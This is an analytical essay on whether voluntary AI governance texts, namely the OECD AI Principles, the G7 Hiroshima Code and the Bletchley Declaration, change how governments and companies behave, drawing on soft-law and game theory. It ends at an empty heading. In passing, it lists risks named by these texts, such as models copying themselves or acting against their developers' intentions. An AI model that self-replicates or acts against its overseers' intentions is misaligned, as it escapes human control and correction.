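# Do non-binding declarations and soft law change behaviour in AI governance?

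## What the declarations ask for and how their effect can be measured

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are nearly all voluntary. Governments, and sometimes companies, sign texts about how they will build, use or oversee AI, but no court can enforce them. Three of these texts are discussed most often. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima Code of Conduct for AI developers in October 2023. A few days later, governments at a summit in Britain agreed the Bletchley Declaration. People disagree about whether such texts change what governments and AI companies do. The question is hard to answer because parties tend to sign voluntary agreements that already suit them.

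### Soft law, and why governments chose it

Lawyers use the term soft law for written international or industry commitments that are meant to guide conduct but, unlike hard law (treaties, statutes and regulations), create no legal duty. Soft law includes what diplomats call politically binding commitments, which governments agree to honour without making them a treaty. Breaking one may damage a government's reputation somewhat but is not illegal.

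A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. *IntLawNER* (2026), a dataset for training software to spot legal references, offers a usable test, which is whether states concluded the text as a binding agreement under international law. Some texts called "declarations" meet this test, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not, even though parts of it may reflect customary law, the binding rules that develop from what states do. Mandatory wording does not settle the matter either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 94 requirements worded with "must", most of them outside hard law.

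The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal text behind the AI Principles, is not binding. The OECD describes its Recommendations as a political commitment and expects the governments that join them to do their best to follow them. It could instead have issued a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain.

Speed was one reason to prefer soft law. The OECD's expert group first met in September 2018, and ministers adopted the text eight months later. In 2023, the responsible committee approved an updated definition of an "AI system" on 16 October, and the OECD's Council adopted it on 8 November. Hard law has been slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first AI treaty for signature in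 September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed by March 2026, but Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, found that none had ratified it. Six months later, Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, was still urging states to ratify the treaty so that it could take effect.

Another advantage was broad participation. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a research programme at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, points out that non-binding instruments attract participants more easily because they have no built-in penalty for non-compliance. China and the United States both joined the Bletchley Declaration, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing on a treaty at the same two-day summit. But the lack of a penalty is also the main reason to doubt that joining changes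 anything.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists three uses of AI soft law: it supplies vocabulary for domestic rules, provides evidence that an organisation took due care, and lets a state that will not legislate appear to govern. Soft law has become the normal form of AI governance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes it as faster to develop and more plentiful than hard law, and half of the twenty jurisdictions in the middle-power survey have no binding AI instrument of their own.

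### The OECD AI Principles

The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, and the gains should reach everyone.
- Those who build and run it should respect the law, human rights and democracy, which includes treating people fairly and protecting their privacy.
- They should be open about their systems and help people understand the results.
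- The systems themselves should be robust, secure and safe.
- Those who build and run them should answer for how they work.

The second half recommends that governments do five things: invest in AI research and development, foster the data and computing resources that AI depends on, shape policy so that different countries' rules work together, build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally. Ministers revised the text in May 2024, largely because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Among other things, they added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

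The parties, which the OECD calls Adherents, are governments. Companies are covered only by a clause in which the Council "calls on" all AI actors to apply the principles according to their roles. No company has to accept or acknowledge the call.

At the end of 2023 there were 46 Adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. In May 2024 the OECD (2024) announced 47, now including the EU. Its overview page still gave that figure in 2026, but the figure looks out of date because Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. The Saudi Gazette (*In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation*, 2025) counted Saudi Arabia among ten non-member states. That would put the total at 48 if the ten include the EU, or 49 if they do not.

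To test whether an Adherent could break the Recommendation, it is fair to ask if an outsider could name an act, or a failure to act, that would plainly contradict a given sentence. Most of the text fails this test. For example, "Governments should consider long-term public investment" in AI research, so a government that considers it briefly and then declines has complied. The principles for AI actors come a little closer to passing. Developers should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, so a company that passed off a chatbot as a human employee would seem to be in breach. However, the information need only be "appropriate to the context", which leaves the company room to argue that it complied.

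The document's firmest requirement is that the OECD's digital policy committee report on implementation. In 2019 the Council gave the committee five years to do so, and it reported in April 2024, about four weeks before the deadline. The next report is due by May 2029, with further reports at least every ten years after that.

Between reports, the OECD relies on a twice-yearly survey inviting national contact points to list their governments' AI policies, and it publishes the answers in a database. The OECD (2024) used that database for its five-year report and concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, whereas 41 Adherents had one by January 2024. The database then held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of these initiatives.

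These figures show a great deal of activity, but the report does not account for what governments would have done without the Recommendation. The totals work out to about 18 initiatives per Adherent and about 7 for each of the other 23 jurisdictions. This difference should not be credited to the Recommendation, because Adherents are mostly rich countries with large civil services and technology industries, and would probably write more AI policy anyway. They also have a reason to report more of it, since the database is partly a record of how well they are meeting their commitments.

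In February 2026, the OECD published a national index, the newest tool for tracking progress on the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). The OECD says the index focuses on the five recommendations to governments. The five principles, the half of the Recommendation that applies to companies, still lack a comparable measure.

### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on the OECD Principles and narrows the audience to the organisations that develop the most advanced AI, whether companies, universities or public bodies. It sets out eleven actions:

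1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publicly report each system's capabilities, limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
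6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated content.
8. Prioritise research that reduces risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change and global health.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data that goes into AI systems.

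The first action lists some specific dangers for developers to address, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. This list is more concrete than anything in the OECD text.

It is unclear who has promised what under the Code. The G7's members wrote it as "voluntary guidance" for organisations that mostly had no part in drafting it, and the G7 (2023) leaders "welcome" it in their statement that October. The Code mostly uses "should" and "are encouraged to", but in four places it has organisations "commit" to devote attention to the listed risks, to work with others on reducing them, to conduct research and to invest in mitigation tools. These commitments apply only to organisations that endorse the Code. Other governments can show support by joining a Friends Group that Japan launched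 in 2024, but this puts no new duty on developers. The group had 66 countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

Some of the Code's eleven actions are specific enough that a company could clearly fail to meet them. Under action 3, developers should publish a report for every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations. If a company launched a major model without a report, anyone could see that it had failed, though the company could still dispute what "significant" means. Under action 6, developers should have a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. This is also specific, but outsiders mostly cannot tell whether a company has such a programme. Only a few of the promises in the Code are both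 specific and visible enough for outsiders to check.

The G7 governments, for their part, committed to develop proposals for monitoring tools. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* followed in February 2025 and lets organisations publish accounts of their practices. The whole Code was presented as something to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". On that description, its success would depend partly on the approaches that replace it.

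### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented at the summit of 1–2 November 2023. They include the G7 members and China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

Much of the text records what governments recognised. They described particular risks at the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, and accepted that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. They also acknowledged that developers do not fully understand what their models can do, and that a model might not act as people intend.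 Getting China and the United States to sign a shared description of the problem was an achievement of a sort, but it commits nobody to a remedy.

The governments' commitments take up less of the text. The word "resolve" appears four times, each time introducing a form of co-operation: to work together for safe AI, to intensify and broaden joint work on frontier risks, to support an international network of scientific research, and to keep up a global dialogue. The governments also set a two-part agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing "respective risk-based policies" in each country. The text acknowledges that national approaches to the second part may differ, so a country that passed a strict licensing law and one that passed nothing could both claim to be following it.

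No company was a party to the Declaration. The signatories said that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities.

The Bletchley Declaration contains few, if any, commitments that a government could break. Withdrawing from all international work on AI safety would presumably be a breach, but almost any other conduct is consistent with the text. The governments set up no secretariat, reporting duty or review. The nearest thing to a deadline is the line "We look forward to meeting again in 2024", which they did, in Seoul that May.

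In all three documents, the commitments that outsiders could most easily check were procedural ones to write a report, propose monitoring tools or hold another meeting. The governments and the OECD kept all of them. This is worth knowing because many international bodies miss their own deadlines, but it shows almost nothing about how anyone builds or regulates AI.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance is how closely a party's actions match its promise, whatever the cause. It is easy to confuse with effect, which is the difference between what the party does and what it would have done without the promise.

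Suppose twenty AI companies sign a declaration, each promising to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Two years later, sixteen have published one, so compliance is 80%. If thirteen would have published one anyway, because their customers or staff wanted one, then the declaration changed the behaviour of three companies out of twenty, an effect of 15 percentage points.

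Anyone with a web browser can count the sixteen companies that published, but nobody can observe the thirteen that would have published without signing, because the companies did sign. The effect of signing depends on that second number. If all sixteen would have published anyway, compliance is still 80% but the effect is zero. If only four would have, the effect is 60 percentage points. Most of the research on AI commitments measures compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, scores companies on what they did after promising.

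An obvious remedy is to compare signatories with companies that did not sign. Suppose there are twenty of those as well, and four have published a framework, or 20%. The gap between the groups is 60 points, four times the true effect. The arithmetic shows where the rest comes from:

gap between the groups = effect + head start of the signatories

80 − 20 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 20) = 15 + 45

The 65 percent represents the thirteen companies out of twenty that would have published anyway. The 45 points come from selection. Parties tend to sign what they already do or intend to do, so their compliance looks like an effect of signing. Comparing signatories before and after they sign does not solve the problem either, because if frameworks were spreading through the industry anyway, the measured effect would include the whole trend.

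Selection is easy to spot because the parties often announce it. When the G7 released the Hiroshima Code, the AI company Inflection declared its support in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. One of its reasons was that the Code built on existing commitments, such as those companies had made at the White House that July. Such a company can comply with much of the Code without changing what it does. Repeating a promise to seven governments may still make it harder to drop later, when keeping it has become more difficult. A count of who complies in the first year would miss that effect.

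The possible size of an effect depends on the commitment's depth, which is how far it asks a party to depart from what it would do anyway. Suppose the same twenty companies make a harder promise, to hold back every major model until an outside tester has reported on it. Eight keep the promise, and none of the twenty would have held back their models without it. Compliance is only 40%, but the effect is 40 percentage points, well over twice that of the easier pledge. Ranking the two pledges by compliance would put the easier one first, even though it changed behaviour less.

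By this standard the three declarations are mostly shallow. A government that was already writing an AI strategy gave up little by joining the OECD Principles, and the Bletchley signatories left one another free to choose their own policies. Depth varies from party to party. Publishing test results requires little change from a laboratory that already runs the tests, but much more from a rival that has never employed anyone to run them. Legal force does not guarantee depth either. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the Council of Europe's treaty sets out principles that each country puts into effect through its own law, with a choice about how far to cover private companies. A state could therefore ratify the treaty and change rather little.

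A count of signatories can also be a poor measure of a declaration's effect for two other reasons. A declaration may influence companies that never signed it, for instance by prompting investors to ask about safety frameworks. Comparing signatories with other companies would then understate the effect. A declaration may also do harm. If a government cites a voluntary code as its reason for not passing a law that would have achieved more, the code's effect is negative even if every company complies.

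### Four things that could change

"Behaviour" covers a lot of ground, and different kinds of evidence reach different parts of it.

| What could change | What a change would look like | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | A definition from a declaration turns up in a statute | Comparison of dated texts |
| Institutions | A government founds a body to test AI models | Tracing of events through documents, budgets and interviews |
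| Conduct | A company runs a safety test it would have skipped | Scorecards, company reports and interviews for compliance; experiments and statistics for effect |
| Harm | Fewer or less severe accidents and attacks | Incident records and long-run statistics, where the harm is common enough to count |

Influence is easiest to prove for the effects at the top of the table. If legislators copy an unusual phrase from a declaration, the match is good evidence of where they got it. But a copied definition may not change what anyone does. For institutions, the dates matter most. If a government had announced a testing body before the summit, the summit did not cause it, though it may have affected the body's size or its foreign partnerships. Interviews help here, but officials who negotiated a declaration are apt to think well of it.

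Effects on conduct are the hardest to measure, because selection distorts them most. Researchers can avoid this in experiments by choosing at random who makes a pledge, so that people who pledge don't differ systematically at the outset from people who don't. They can do this with students or small firms but not with the handful of companies that build frontier models, which makes the experiments less realistic. With so few companies to compare, no statistical method can separate the effect of signing from everything else that distinguishes one company from another. Older agreements in other fields have many more parties and decades of records, so they can show what soft law is capable of, provided the comparison with AI holds up.

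The Bletchley governments said they were worried about harm, but there may never be a usable count of the worst kind. Ten years without an AI catastrophe could mean that the declarations helped prevent one, but it could equally mean that the danger was always small or that everybody was lucky.

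## Theories of why unenforceable promises are kept or broken

Nobody can observe what a government or company would have done without signing a declaration, so it helps to know how signing one could change conduct. Legal scholars and political scientists studied this question long before AI, mostly for arms control, trade and pollution. Some think unenforceable promises can change behaviour under the right conditions, while others think parties mainly keep such promises when doing so requires little sacrifice.

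### Why governments make promises they cannot enforce

According to Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation, and governments use them for serious matters as well as small ones. An informal bargain ended the Cuban missile crisis. Lipson also describes how the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates depended in its last years on an unspoken agreement that European central banks would not convert most of their dollars into gold. Germany and France abandoned the agreement once they believed the United States had stopped keeping its side, which was to restrain inflation and avoid large deficits.

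A government that makes a treaty stakes its national reputation on the promise, which makes the promise easier to believe. Sometimes it would rather stake less. An informal agreement also lets it avoid a fight over ratification, settle things quickly and quietly, and change the terms or withdraw later. These explanations are plausible, but two decades after they were proposed, Koremenos (2011) noted that, to her knowledge, nobody had tested them systematically.

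In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) find it odd that states often negotiate important agreements and then declare them unenforceable, since large firms rarely do this. One explanation they give is that breaking a treaty destroys value. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, so the two together are no poorer, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation that nobody else gains. Harsher penalties prevent more breaches but destroy more value when a breach happens anyway.

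Suppose two states consider 100 equally likely futures. In 75, both would keep either a treaty or a softer promise. In five, they would keep a treaty but break a softer promise, so a treaty would prevent a combined loss of 30 each time, or 150 in all. In the other 20, one state would break even a treaty, and each breach would do 10 more damage than breaking a softer promise, or 200 more in all. The two states therefore do better with soft law, and a state may choose it in good faith because it thinks a breach is fairly likely.

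Political scientists often score agreements on three scales: obligation (how far the text creates a legal duty), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) and delegation (how far the parties let others interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes). The Bletchley Declaration scores low on all three. The Hiroshima Code has no legal force either, but its call for a published report on every significant new release is fairly precise. The OECD Recommendation involves a little delegation, since a committee has to report on how governments carry it out.

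### Two games

Whether parties keep an unenforceable promise depends on what they would gain by breaking it. Two simple games with invented payoffs illustrate this.

In the first, two countries are each choosing the format in which AI companies must report accidents. Country A prefers format 1 and country B prefers format 2, but each would rather match the other than use its preferred format alone. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

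| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

If the two countries sign a declaration that names format 1, each can expect the other to use it. B would have preferred format 2, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 3 to 0. The declaration needs no enforcement because neither country gains by breaking it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the declaration makes format 1 a focal point, the option each player expects the other to choose.

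Guzman and Meyer give the example of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, through which 27 members coordinate on the same procedures for inspecting ships. The choice of an Olympic host is an even purer case of coordination. Several countries want the Games, but once the International Olympic Committee has picked a city, the losers do not stage rival ones. Some of the content of AI declarations also helps states coordinate. A shared definition of an "AI system", for example, is useful to a government largely because other governments use it too. But states can misjudge whether they are in a coordination game, and the game can change, so they sometimes want a treaty even for coordination.

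The second game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two AI companies promise to hold back each new model until they have tested it for severe risks. Testing takes time, so a company that skips it can win customers from one that does not.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| A skips | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

A gains 10 by skipping the tests, whatever B does. A gets 30 instead of 20 if B tests, and 10 instead of 0 if B skips. B is in the same position, so both skip and get 10 each, although each would have got 20 if both had tested.

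If the companies sign a declaration promising to test and nothing else changes, the payoffs in the table stay the same, so each company still gains 10 by breaking its word. A also learns little about B's plans from the promise, because a company that meant to skip the tests would sign too.

Real companies may face a milder dilemma. A developer that expected an untested model to ruin it would run the tests even without the declaration. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, finds that informal arrangements can survive in mild prisoner's dilemmas when the parties have alternatives to the arrangement. But where the gain from cheating is large, a promise needs some other support.

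### When a promise is worth keeping

A party that cares only about its own payoff will keep a promise if

pR + F ≥ G

where p is the chance of being caught, R is the cost of being caught, F is the expected value of the future cooperation that a breach would put at stake, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. Guzman and Meyer describe the core of this comparison when they write about a state that is tempted to cheat. It multiplies the chance of being caught by the sanction and weighs the result against the short-term gain. F covers what the party stands to lose if its partners stop cooperating in return.

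For the two AI companies, G is 10. Suppose they have no other dealings with each other, so F is 0, and that a company caught skipping its tests would lose 20 in customers, staff and goodwill. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of finding out, the expected loss from cheating is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is less than 10, so the companies break the promise. If a reporting scheme raises the chance to 60 percent, the expected loss is 12 and they keep it. The break-even chance is 50 percent. Monitoring has changed the companies' conduct even though the law provides no penalty.

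Raustiala (2010) argues in *Information and International Agreements*, a study of nearly 200 treaties, that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. A procedural clause about reporting can therefore matter more than a paragraph about catastrophe.

Monitoring does nothing, however, if nobody reacts to what it finds. Even certain detection would not deter the companies if R were 0, or even 8. Scholars disagree about how much this matters in practice. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, quote the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argued that a high chance of discovery deters violators, whatever the prospect of sanctions, by reducing their expected gain. In the formula, discovery would lower G. This makes sense for a secret weapon, which is worth less once rivals know about it,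 but less sense for a skipped safety test, where the gain is an earlier launch that everyone can see anyway.

Downs and colleagues respond with the example of the naval limits that the great powers agreed in Washington in the 1920s. Japan broke them systematically and often in secret, and the United States missed most of the violations. Even when American officials knew of or suspected a violation, domestic politics got in the way of a response. Better monitoring would have raised the chance of detection (p), but the response (R) might have stayed close to zero.

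A larger F makes up for weaker monitoring. If the two AI companies also warned each other about cyberattacks, and a breach put 4 units of that help at risk, the promise would hold even with a 30 percent chance of detection, because 6 + 4 = 10. Such reciprocity works best between two parties. Guzman and Meyer credit it for a century of compliance with the boundary waters treaty between Canada and the United States. But if one small country broke a large environmental agreement, the others would be unlikely to start polluting in response. The same is probably true of the Bletchley Declaration, because a government whose neighbour neglected AI safety would gain little by neglecting it too.

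### How a declaration can change the calculation

A declaration can change behaviour in a coordination game just by providing a focal point, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to change at least one term of the formula. It could do so through reputation, domestic groups, learning or preparation for hard law.

Reputation mostly affects R. When a party breaks a public promise, others who find out trust its next promise less, so it has to offer more to get the same deal. This can work without a court if the party expects to need trust again. Lipson found that nineteenth-century governments tended to settle their old defaults when they were thinking of asking for new loans. Reputation fails when a party already has a bad name and so has little to lose, or when it values the present so far above the future that it will give up its good name for a quick gain. An AI company that thinks the next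 two years will decide the future of the whole industry may reason this way. Outsiders may also be unable to tell who was at fault, particularly when a promise is as vague as most in the AI declarations.

Domestic groups can raise both p and R. A government signs a text, perhaps with no intention of changing anything, and its citizens quote the text back at it. They look for breaches that foreign governments would miss or ignore, and publicising those breaches hurts the government politically at home. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc used the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 in this way. The groups need a sentence specific enough to quote and enough freedom to organise, or at least allies abroad who have that freedom. In a company, staff might play the same role. Guzman and Meyer report Raustiala's argument that domestic campaigners usually press for binding agreements, because they think these work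 better and because the greater publicity gives them more openings to influence policy. Guzman and Meyer reply that experienced campaigners should learn when soft law would serve them better.

Learning can change G, because parties may not know at the start how much of a burden a promise will be. A company that builds a testing team to keep a pledge may find that testing delays a launch by two weeks rather than the three months it feared, or that it catches faults customers would have complained about. Regular meetings and published reports spread such discoveries to others. A company may also find that testing is expensive and useless, which would weaken its reasons for keeping the pledge.

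The parties may also learn that the rule is wrong. Soft law makes it easier for one of them to depart from a rule openly and invite the rest to follow, which can be quicker than renegotiating when every member has a veto. Guzman and Meyer describe how the United States did this with the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 45 states set non-binding limits on nuclear exports. The guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India anyway in 2005–2006, and in September 2008, after much criticism, the group changed its guidelines to allow such trade. A state trying to change a rule has to act in public, unlike a cheat, which wants its partners to carry on as before, though the result may feel much the same to weaker members.

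Negotiators can also use a declaration to test wording for hard law, see what proves workable, and give legislators a draft that many parties have already accepted. Soft law can also make a vague binding rule specific enough to apply, as the nuclear export guidelines did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's general duty not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. A soft commitment can also harden, meaning that it becomes law or a condition of market access, funding or procurement. The prospect of hardening can affect conduct before any law exists, because a company that expects a voluntary test to become a legal requirement has less to gain by skipping it.

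### The argument that parties keep only shallow promises

Downs and colleagues were replying to what they called the managerial school. Its members had found that states comply with most treaties, that enforcement has little to do with this compliance, and that most lapses come from vague wording, a lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic changes. If this were true, it would be encouraging for soft law too, because its lack of enforcement would hardly matter.

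Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think this is weak evidence that enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose what to attempt and rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to break. They imagine a school-board member who has cut the music budget and counts the mistakes at concerts. Her district's orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before but play about as accurately as those in a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

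In a model of a tariff agreement, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them by the same amount. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each needs to threaten only two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of cooperation, so the threatened punishment has to be longer. Even a threat to abandon the agreement permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries value the future. More generally, a deeper promise raises G, so something on the other side of the inequality has to rise too.

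The arms-control record fits this fairly well. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, nevertheless promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The two sides accused each other of violations, but the United States did not exceed the overall limits until December 1986, according to Lipson. This is weaker evidence for the power of an unenforceable promise than it appears, because SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, as Downs and colleagues point out, and its limits were close to what both sides were planning anyway.

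They found a similar pattern in ozone and trade agreements. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In world trade, by contrast, governments accepted deeper commitments together with faster and more automatic procedures for punishing violations.

The strongest counterexamples to Downs and colleagues' argument are the arms agreements from the end of the Cold War. One eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that these agreements were as deep as they look, because the baseline came from the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. Their doubt is reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if its baseline can be changed after the fact. They also concede that showing compliance figures are misleading does not prove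 that enforcement matters. If most regulation turned out to be a matter of coordination, their argument would lose its force.

A more direct reply comes from Guzman and Meyer, who argue that in many circumstances soft law changes behaviour more than hard law would, because a state that gives up legal force should be able to get stronger terms in exchange. Suppose a government would accept a 5 percent cut in pollution in a treaty but 20 percent in a declaration. If it would fully honour the treaty but get only halfway to the declaration's target, the declaration would still cut pollution by twice as much. This reply works only if governments ask for more when they give up legal force. The Bletchley Declaration does not support this argument, because governments gave up legal force and still asked for very little.

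The sceptics' argument concerns unenforced promises, so it applies to most treaties as well as to soft law, since most treaties provide for no sanctions. It also leaves open whether soft law could work if it were enforced. Downs and colleagues suspected that the most effective enforcement might be decentralised, with parties acting on their own rather than through a central body. Banks and investors have put pressure of that kind on countries that ignored financial standards, and in principle customers, insurers or governments buying software could do the same to AI companies.

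### Declarations as a substitute for law

Another objection is that voluntary promises displace laws that would have done more. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of research at Arizona State University, lists avoiding inflexible regulation among the reasons organisations comply with soft law. Video-game publishers, for example, created a rating system to keep the government out of their business. The threat of regulation can produce a voluntary scheme that works, but the scheme may then remove the threat. Suppose an AI company stands to lose 20 units if caught cheating, 15 of them from the risk of provoking a strict law. If legislators see the pledge and lose interest, R falls to 5, and a company that gains 10 by cheating would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

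In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), Floridi calls the wider problem a governance illusion. Politicians can point to a declaration as evidence of progress, the public reasonably assumes somebody is in charge, and campaigners use up their limited time on advisory panels and drafting sessions. People harmed by AI systems may then be worse off than if nobody had signed anything, because pressure for real regulation has weakened.

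A voluntary commitment could certainly displace a law, but only where a law was in prospect. A parliament with a bill before it can drop the bill in favour of a voluntary code. At the international level, the alternative to the Bletchley Declaration was almost certainly no agreement, since the United States and China had no treaty on frontier AI ready to sign. The objection is therefore stronger against national and company codes than against declarations among rival powers. It also applies to binding agreements. Floridi supports it with contested evidence that ratifying human rights treaties, which are binding, is sometimes associated with worse conduct.

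Floridi, who advised or belonged to the initiatives he names, describes with some regret how technology companies produced codes and ethics boards from 2004 to 2019 without changing much at the top. The EU then passed binding laws on data, digital markets and AI. This sequence could mean that the empty codes delayed legislation for 15 years, or that their visible failure helped bring it about.

### Normative inflation

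Floridi's main argument is that as declarations accumulate, each new one counts for less if nothing follows, a process Floridi compares to printing money. Each organisation has a reason to issue its own principles and present them as historic. *Soft law 2.0* counted 634 AI soft-law programmes by the end of 2019, before any of the AI summits. An early declaration may settle an agenda, and a second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth the effect has nearly gone.

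Floridi thinks three things drive the decline. People tire of hearing that every summit is decisive. They come to see the summits as theatre, and their distrust spreads to other institutions. The companies' incentives also stay the same, so they sign, because signing does them no harm and refusing looks bad, and then change very little. He adapts Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who lost his credibility by raising false alarms. In Floridi's version the wolf is real every time, but the villagers learn that nobody will do anything about it.

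He does not condemn all soft law. Some of it is "iterative", meaning that it moves towards a binding rule, as decades of non-binding principles on data protection did before the EU's data protection law. The rest is "substitutive" and takes the place of enforcement. He offers four signs that a text may be iterative:

- It has an expiry date or a review.
- It describes itself as a step towards a binding instrument, with a timeline.
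- It gives particular tasks to identifiable parties.
- It requires monitoring or reporting.

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and he puts the Bletchley Declaration and the statements from the later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi in that group. He makes a partial exception for the OECD Principles.

The four signs are useful, but they do not all support his gloomy conclusion. He does not apply them to the Hiroshima Code, which would do rather well. It addresses a defined group of developers, the G7 presented it as a stopgap while governments worked on more lasting rules, and a reporting framework followed, though the Code gives no timeline for binding rules. Sixteen companies also made their own pledges at the Seoul summit, so it is at least clear who made them.

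There is little evidence for inflation itself. Floridi draws on research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings when no visible danger follows, but his claim is about real dangers that institutions fail to act on. He also acknowledges that a declaration backed by credible enforcement keeps its influence. A slow start need not mean failure either. The first nuclear explosions came in 1945, the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Floridi replies that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology did, and that the most powerful players benefit from keeping the rules fragmented. He accepts that he would be proved wrong by a finding that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely.

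### Where the predictions differ

Both defenders and sceptics of soft law expect high compliance in the first years, so observing it cannot settle their dispute. Defenders would say that the promise caused the compliance, while sceptics would say that the parties chose a promise that was easy to keep. The two sides' expectations differ on other points that researchers can observe.

| What to observe | If unenforceable promises change conduct | If the sceptics are right |
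|---|---|---|
| Conduct before and after signing | Parties leave their earlier path, even where this is costly | Earlier trends continue, and parties avoid or break the costly promises |
| New monitoring without a legal penalty | Conduct improves as breaches become easier to see | Reports multiply, but conduct improves only where someone punishes the laggards |
| Legislation | Voluntary texts speed up binding rules and supply their wording | Legislators cite voluntary texts as a reason to wait |
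| Repeated declarations | Later texts are more specific, and parties act on them | Later texts repeat the earlier ones, and parties pay less attention |
| A rise in the gain from breaking a promise | Most parties keep it for a time at their own expense | Parties soon drop it, reinterpret it or rewrite it |

The last row is the hardest test because it distinguishes keeping a promise from doing what was already convenient. An AI company that has pledged to test its models before release gives up little by doing so while it is well ahead of its rivals. Its conduct is more informative when a rival releases a better model and its own tests are still unfinished.

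## What governments did after the Bletchley Declaration

In the three years after Bletchley, governments opened institutes to test AI models, linked the institutes in a network, commissioned an international scientific report, persuaded several companies to share models before release, and signed more declarations. One way to find out what the summit contributed is to trace these events and check what each government had planned before November 2023.

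Dates can rule out the summit as a cause more easily than they can establish it as one, since an institute that opened afterwards might have opened anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the alarm that followed gave governments a reason both to hold a summit and to hire people who could test models. Some apparent effects of Bletchley were therefore probably effects of ChatGPT. Announcements from the weeks just before the summit are especially hard to classify, because governments had known about it since June and had time to prepare something for it.

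### The safety institutes

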